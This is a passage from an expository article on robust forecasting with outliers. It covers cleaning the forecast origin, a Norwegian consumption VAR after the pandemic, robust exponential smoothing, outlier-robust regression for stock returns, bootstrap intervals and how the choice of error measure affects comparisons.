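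The last row assumes that the forecaster recognises every bad value and replaces it with the forecast the model made one period earlier. The BIP recursion and robust filters produce a cleaned last value as a by-product, but users of M-estimators, trimmed squares and robust autocorrelations need to check the forecast origin separately.

### When cleaning the origin is a mistake

A surprising last value may be a recording error, a real shock or the start of a level shift, and Chen and Liu's result means that a forecaster cannot tell which from the series alone. Suppose φ = 0.8, the model's forecast for the last period was 0, and the recorded value is 5. The table shows how far off later forecasts will be, ignoring new innovations.

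| What the 5 was | Kept, 1 step | Replaced, 1 step | Kept, 4 steps | Replaced, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording error | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Real shock | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Start of a level shift | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 5 |

If a level shift can be ruled out, replacing the value gives a smaller expected squared error than keeping it when a recording error is more likely than a real shock. But the expected squared error is smallest when the forecaster keeps a share of the surprise equal to the probability that it was real. With a 30% chance of a real shock, the forecast should start from 1.5 instead of 0 (replacing the value) or 5 (keeping it). A possible level shift is a reason to keep more of the surprise.

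Waiting one period helps a great deal, because the next value will be near 0 after a recording error and near 4 or 5 otherwise.

### Norwegian consumption after the pandemic

Statistics Norway's researchers tested this choice on real data. Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2024), in *Getting Back on Track*, forecast household consumption with a VAR for cointegrated series, which keep a stable long-run relation. The series were the logarithms of consumption, income and wealth, quarterly from 1983, and the model had six lags. Consumption fell by almost 20% in the first half of 2020. The researchers marked the nine quarters from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2022 as extreme and compared three treatments:

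- Additive corrections replace consumption in those quarters with the model's own predictions, both in estimation and at the forecast origin.
- Innovation corrections add a dummy variable for each of the nine quarters to every equation. This removes the quarters from the estimation, but the forecasts still start from the recorded values.
- The third model has no corrections.

The table shows the root mean squared errors of the consumption forecasts up to the second quarter of 2024, in percent.

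| Last quarter used | Additive | Innovation | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first quarter | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 2022, second quarter | 4.9 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

By the second quarter of 2022, consumption had returned to its earlier path. Additive corrections cut the error by 40 to 50% when the sample included that normal quarter, but barely reduced it otherwise. The normal quarter did not protect the other two models from the pandemic data, because they used six lags and their first forecast still relied on five pandemic quarters.

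The long-run coefficients hardly differed between the models. In the sample ending in the first quarter of 2022, consumption closed an estimated 22% of its gap from the long-run relation each quarter with additive corrections, 24% with innovation corrections and 27% with none. Much of the difference in accuracy therefore probably came from the forecast origin.

Boug and colleagues also derive when additive corrections should win. For a single series with one lag and known coefficients, suppose the last n values are additive outliers and the final one has size θ. The mean squared error of the next forecast is

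σ²(1 + φ² + … + φ^(2n)) with additive corrections

σ² + φ²θ² with innovation corrections or none

The corrected forecast is unbiased, but it uses a prediction made n periods earlier, so its uncertainty grows with the length of the episode. Additive corrections improve accuracy if the size of the final outlier, θ, satisfies θ² > σ²(1 + φ² + … + φ^(2n−2)). With φ = 0.8, the final outlier must be larger than one innovation standard deviation if n = 1 and larger than 1.65 standard deviations if n = 9. For a series close to a random walk, the threshold for n = 9 is about three standard deviations.

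These formulas assume that the series returns to its old path at once. In simulations, Boug and colleagues relaxed this assumption by lowering the intercept of the consumption equation from the middle of the outlier episode until three quarters after it. None of the models allowed for the change. The table shows root mean squared errors, in percent, over the next eight quarters for models with two lags, based on 10,000 simulated samples.

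| | Additive | Innovation | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers only | 3.4 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Outliers and intercept shift | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| The same, with one quarter after the outliers | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

When the data included the shift but no normal quarter, innovation corrections gave the most accurate forecasts. With four lags instead of two, additive corrections gave less accurate forecasts than innovation corrections or no corrections. After one more observation, additive corrections again gave more accurate forecasts than innovation corrections, but forecasts without corrections were almost as accurate as those with additive corrections.

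The Norwegian data cover one episode and two starting dates, and the researchers chose the nine quarters after seeing the recovery. A forecaster in early 2022 would have needed information from outside the series to expect that recovery, such as Norway's lifting of most restrictions in February. Boug and colleagues expect innovation corrections to be more suitable after a financial crisis or a war, when recovery may take years.

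### Robust exponential smoothing

Firms that need thousands of forecasts a day cannot examine each last value by hand. Many use exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form updates an estimate of the series' current level:

ℓ_t = α y_t + (1 − α) ℓ_{t−1}

The latest level ℓ_t is the forecast for every later period. In this section, α is a smoothing weight between 0 and 1, not the tail index. Other versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. An outlier of size ω moves the next forecast by αω, and the effect is then multiplied by 1 − α each period.

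A robust version by Crevits and Croux, in *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, caps each surprise before it enters the level. If ŷ_t is the forecast for period t and σ̂_t the current scale of the forecast errors, the program replaces y_t with

y*_t = y_t if |y_t − ŷ_t| ≤ 3σ̂_t

y*_t = ŷ_t + 3σ̂_t or ŷ_t − 3σ̂_t otherwise, whichever is nearer to y_t

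With normal errors and a correct scale, the cap affects only 0.27% of observations. The scale also adapts:

σ̂_t² = 0.9 σ̂²_{t−1} + 0.1 ρ((y_t − ŷ_t)/σ̂_{t−1}) σ̂²_{t−1}

Here ρ is the bisquare loss, scaled to a maximum of 4.12, so one observation can raise σ̂ by at most 15%. The program sets the smoothing weights by minimising a τ-scale of the one-step forecast errors.

With α = 0.36, a recording error of ten standard deviations raises the next ordinary forecast by 3.6 standard deviations and the capped forecast by 1.2. If the series has instead moved up permanently by ten standard deviations, the ordinary forecast is still 1.7 standard deviations too low after four periods at the new level, and the capped forecast is 3.9 too low.

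Crevits and Croux first tested the method on simulated series of 40 observations from fifteen smoothing models, letting the program select the model. On clean series, the robust method's one-step root mean squared errors were 0 to 8% larger than those of the ordinary method. When 5% of observations had additional errors with twenty times the usual standard deviation, the ordinary method's errors were 1.8 to 3.4 times as large as the robust method's. The values to be forecast contained no outliers.

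They then forecast the 3,003 yearly, quarterly and monthly series of the M3 forecasting competition. The table shows absolute errors as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome.

| Periods ahead | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary | 8.5 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| Mean, robust | 9.5 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| Median, ordinary | 3.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
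| Median, robust | 3.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 10.1 |

The robust method had the larger mean error at nine of the ten horizons reported. The median errors were almost equal, so the choice of method made little difference for a typical series, but the robust method did much worse in some. This is probably because many surprises in real series are lasting changes, and the cap delays the method's response to them. Crevits and Croux recommend their method only for series that contain outliers. In one quarterly series, for example, the last observation before the forecasts was an outlier, and the robust forecasts were far more accurate.

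Another option is to leave the recursion alone and use a robust loss only to estimate the smoothing weights. Barrow, Kourentzes and colleagues, in *Automatic robust estimation for exponential smoothing*, tested this on the M3 series, 229 weekly series from a maker of consumer goods, and 89 series of Australian tourism. One of their losses was the pseudo-Huber loss, a smooth version of Huber's:

q²[√(1 + (e/q)²) − 1]

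Here e is the one-step error. For each series, the program chooses the threshold q that gives the most accurate forecasts on the last fifth of the estimation sample.

They compared these losses with methods from machine learning. Boosting fits the model repeatedly, giving more weight each time to badly predicted observations, and combines the forecasts. Inverse boosting gives these observations less weight. Bagging averages forecasts from many resampled versions of the series. The table shows average errors divided by those from Gaussian maximum likelihood, so values below 1 are improvements. Bias is the size of the average signed error.

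| Method | Absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Huber loss | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| Absolute loss | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| Inverse boosting | 0.991 | 0.978 |
| Bagging | 1.003 | 1.023 |
| Boosting | 1.106 | 1.168 |
| Huber loss | 1.274 | 1.255 |

The pseudo-Huber loss improved accuracy in all six groups of series, by 0.1% to 2.9%. Boosting made forecasts worse, as one would expect of a method that concentrates on outliers.

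Huber's loss was among the best methods by average rank, so its poor result came from a few extreme failures. Barrow and colleagues' formula for this loss switches from e² to |e| at the threshold, without the constants that join the two pieces in the usual definition. If their program used this formula, the jump in the loss could explain the failures.

These gains are small, and most of them came from the consumer-goods and tourism series. But the pseudo-Huber loss reduced errors by 0.1% to 2.0% in the four groups of M3 series, on which the capped method lost accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different error measures and ways of choosing the model, but it suggests that the cap did more harm than the robust choice of smoothing weights.

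### Stock returns from 2000 to 2023

A forecaster using regression can also either limit the influence of outliers or remove them. Gao and Moon (2024), in *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers*, give each observation its own outlier term, as Kim does in the robust VAR. An L1 penalty on the size of these terms gives Huber's estimator. An L0 limit on their number gives least trimmed squares, because an observation with a free outlier term no longer affects the coefficients. In their simulations, when the outliers were correlated with the regressors, the L1 and LAD estimates were biased, but the L0 estimates had almost no bias.

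They used both LAD and least squares to forecast the monthly return on the S&P 500 in excess of the Treasury bill rate. The regressions had twelve predictors, such as the dividend yield and inflation, and used a ten-year moving window. The table shows mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

| Period | L0 | L1 | LAD | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to December 2023 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.41 |
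| March to November 2000 | 4.09 | 4.55 | 4.50 | 4.74 |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | 9.37 | 9.06 | 13.89 | 10.82 |
| February to April 2020 | 67.58 | 74.93 | 110.73 | 79.88 |
| April 2020 to December 2023 | 3.32 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.40 |

Over the whole period, the mean squared error of the L0 forecasts was 10% smaller than that of least squares, while LAD's was 17% larger. In the financial crisis, L1 did slightly better than L0. That crisis and the three pandemic months make up 22 of the 288 months but account for almost two-thirds of L0's total gain over least squares. In the last period in the table, L0's gain was 2%.

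None of these forecasts was useful in absolute terms. Calculated from the published index levels, the figure for predicting an excess return of zero every month would have been about 2 for the whole period and about 13 for the three pandemic months. Removing outliers reduced the error caused by fitting twelve weak predictors to ten years of data, but the much simpler forecast of zero would have avoided that error.

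### Forecast intervals

An earlier example showed that additive outliers can make the forecast interval from a least-squares fit more than twice as wide as it should be. Bootstrap intervals have the same problem. The bootstrap simulates future values by drawing from the residuals, so past outliers reappear as future shocks. Estimating the coefficients robustly does not help, because the outliers still leave large residuals.

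The remedy in Beyaztas and Shang (2020), in *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models*, is to shrink those residuals before drawing from them. At each residual, the program compares the estimated density of all the residuals with the density that a normal distribution would imply. If the ratio of the two is r, the weight is

(2√r − 1)/r

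or zero if r is below 1/4. The weight is 1 when the densities agree, 0.19 when residuals of that size are 100 times as common as under normality, and 0.02 when they are 10,000 times as common. The program uses these weights to estimate the coefficients and also multiplies each residual by its weight. A very large residual therefore enters the artificial series as a value near zero.

Beyaztas and Shang simulated autoregressions and VARs with 100 or 250 observations and forecast up to ten periods ahead. They report that when the data contained outliers, their robust method gave narrower prediction intervals than least squares and other robust estimators, with comparable coverage, and that it remained competitive on clean data.

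Narrow intervals are appropriate if the outliers were recording errors and the aim is to predict clean values, but not if the process itself produces the extremes. If 5% of innovations have five times the usual standard deviation, a nominal 95% interval that allows only for ordinary shocks contains 92% of all outcomes but only 30% of those with large shocks. Carriero and colleagues' VAR had this problem when it treated past outliers as missing.

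Student t errors limit the influence of extreme observations on the coefficients but still allow for extremes in the forecast distribution. Kim tested this by forecasting US industrial production growth one month ahead from 120 predictors, using a Bayesian lasso, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero, and a spike-and-slab model, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Kim estimated each model with normal and with t errors and made forecasts for 59 months from January 2020. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the outcome, so higher is better.

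| Model | RMS error, normal | RMS error, t | Log score, normal | Log score, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian lasso | 1.64 | 1.40 | −7.97 | −3.86 |
| Spike-and-slab | 1.84 | 1.51 | −2.79 | −2.05 |

The t errors reduced the two models' out-of-sample root mean squared error by 15% and 18%. Within the estimation sample, the error hardly changed, falling from 0.680 to 0.665 for the lasso and from 0.704 to 0.703 for the other model. The estimated t distributions had about 5 degrees of freedom.

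The log scores improved partly because the normal distribution assigns almost no probability to large forecast errors. An error of fifteen standard deviations lowers the normal log density by about 112, but it lowers the log density of a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom by only about 11.

As with the stock returns, a few months may account for most of the gain. An RMS error of 1.64 over 59 months means that the squared errors sum to 159, and a single miss of 12 percentage points would contribute 144 of that. The results therefore show that t errors helped during and after the pandemic, but do not establish that they would help in an ordinary five-year period.

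### Why the error measure matters

Robust forecasts often look better by absolute error than by squared error. Kim's robust VAR, for example, beat the standard VAR more often by absolute error. Suppose a robust model is off by 1 in each of nine months and by 12 in a crisis month, while a least-squares model is off by 1.5 and 11. The robust model has a lower mean absolute error (2.1 versus 2.45) but a higher root mean squared error (3.9 versus 3.8), because the crisis month makes up most of the total squared error.

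The right measure depends on what forecast errors cost. If a miss of 12 costs twelve times as much as a miss of 1, absolute error is the right measure. If it costs far more than that, perhaps because a firm runs out of cash, squared error reflects the cost more closely.

Some studies leave out the largest errors when measuring forecast accuracy. In *Robust Forecasting of Non-Stationary Time Series*, Croux, Fried and colleagues (2010) forecast by fitting a local straight line to recent values with an MM-estimator, and dropped the largest 20% of squared errors when comparing methods. By this measure, their forecasts in one set of simulations were 4% worse than local least squares on clean series, 38% better with 5% outliers and 50% better with 10%. On 50 days of temperatures in Dresden, they were 7% better.

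Croux and colleagues argue that nobody can predict outliers, so a method should not be penalized for missing them. This is fair when the outliers are recording mistakes. In real data, however, the forecast errors left out of the evaluation may come from turning points that a robust method is slow to follow.

With skewed errors, the methods also estimate different quantities. The mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error, as Barrow and colleagues point out. Suppose the innovations follow an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, so that most are slightly negative and a few are large and positive. Their standard deviation is 1 and their median is −0.31. A LAD forecast with an intercept is 0.31 lower than the mean forecast. Its mean absolute error is 6% smaller, but its mean squared error is 9% larger. The forecast from Huber's estimator,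 with its usual cut-off, is about 0.15 below the mean forecast.

The gap matters most when forecasts are added up. A shop that plans a year's stock from twelve monthly LAD forecasts of such a series would on average order 3.7 standard deviations too little, even though each forecast is the best by absolute error. The forecaster can correct this by keeping the robust slope and adding back the average residual, but every outlier then counts in full again, as it should if the large values are real sales.

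### Forecasting devices for level shifts

"Robust forecasting" also has a second meaning in economics. Boug and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Castle, Michael Clements and David Hendry on forecasting after structural breaks, in which a robust device is one that adapts quickly when the level of a series has shifted. One such device is the intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. For an AR(1) around a mean of zero, it gives

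ŷ_{n+1} = φ̂ y_n + (y_n − φ̂ y_{n−1})

Suppose φ = 0.8 and a series at 0 moves permanently to 5. The ordinary model's one-step forecasts are too low by 1 in every later period, and its twelve-step forecasts are too low by almost 5. The corrected one-step forecast is 9 right after the shift, which is too high by 4, but apart from new innovations it is right from the next period on.

If the 5 was a recording error and the series is still at 0, the corrected forecast of 9 is too high by 9, while the ordinary forecast would have been too high by 4. The next corrected forecast is −4. Even on clean data, the correction doubles the one-step mean squared error, because each forecast error contains the previous innovation as well as the next one. The correction therefore reacts more strongly to a surprising last value than least squares does, whereas outlier-robust methods react less.
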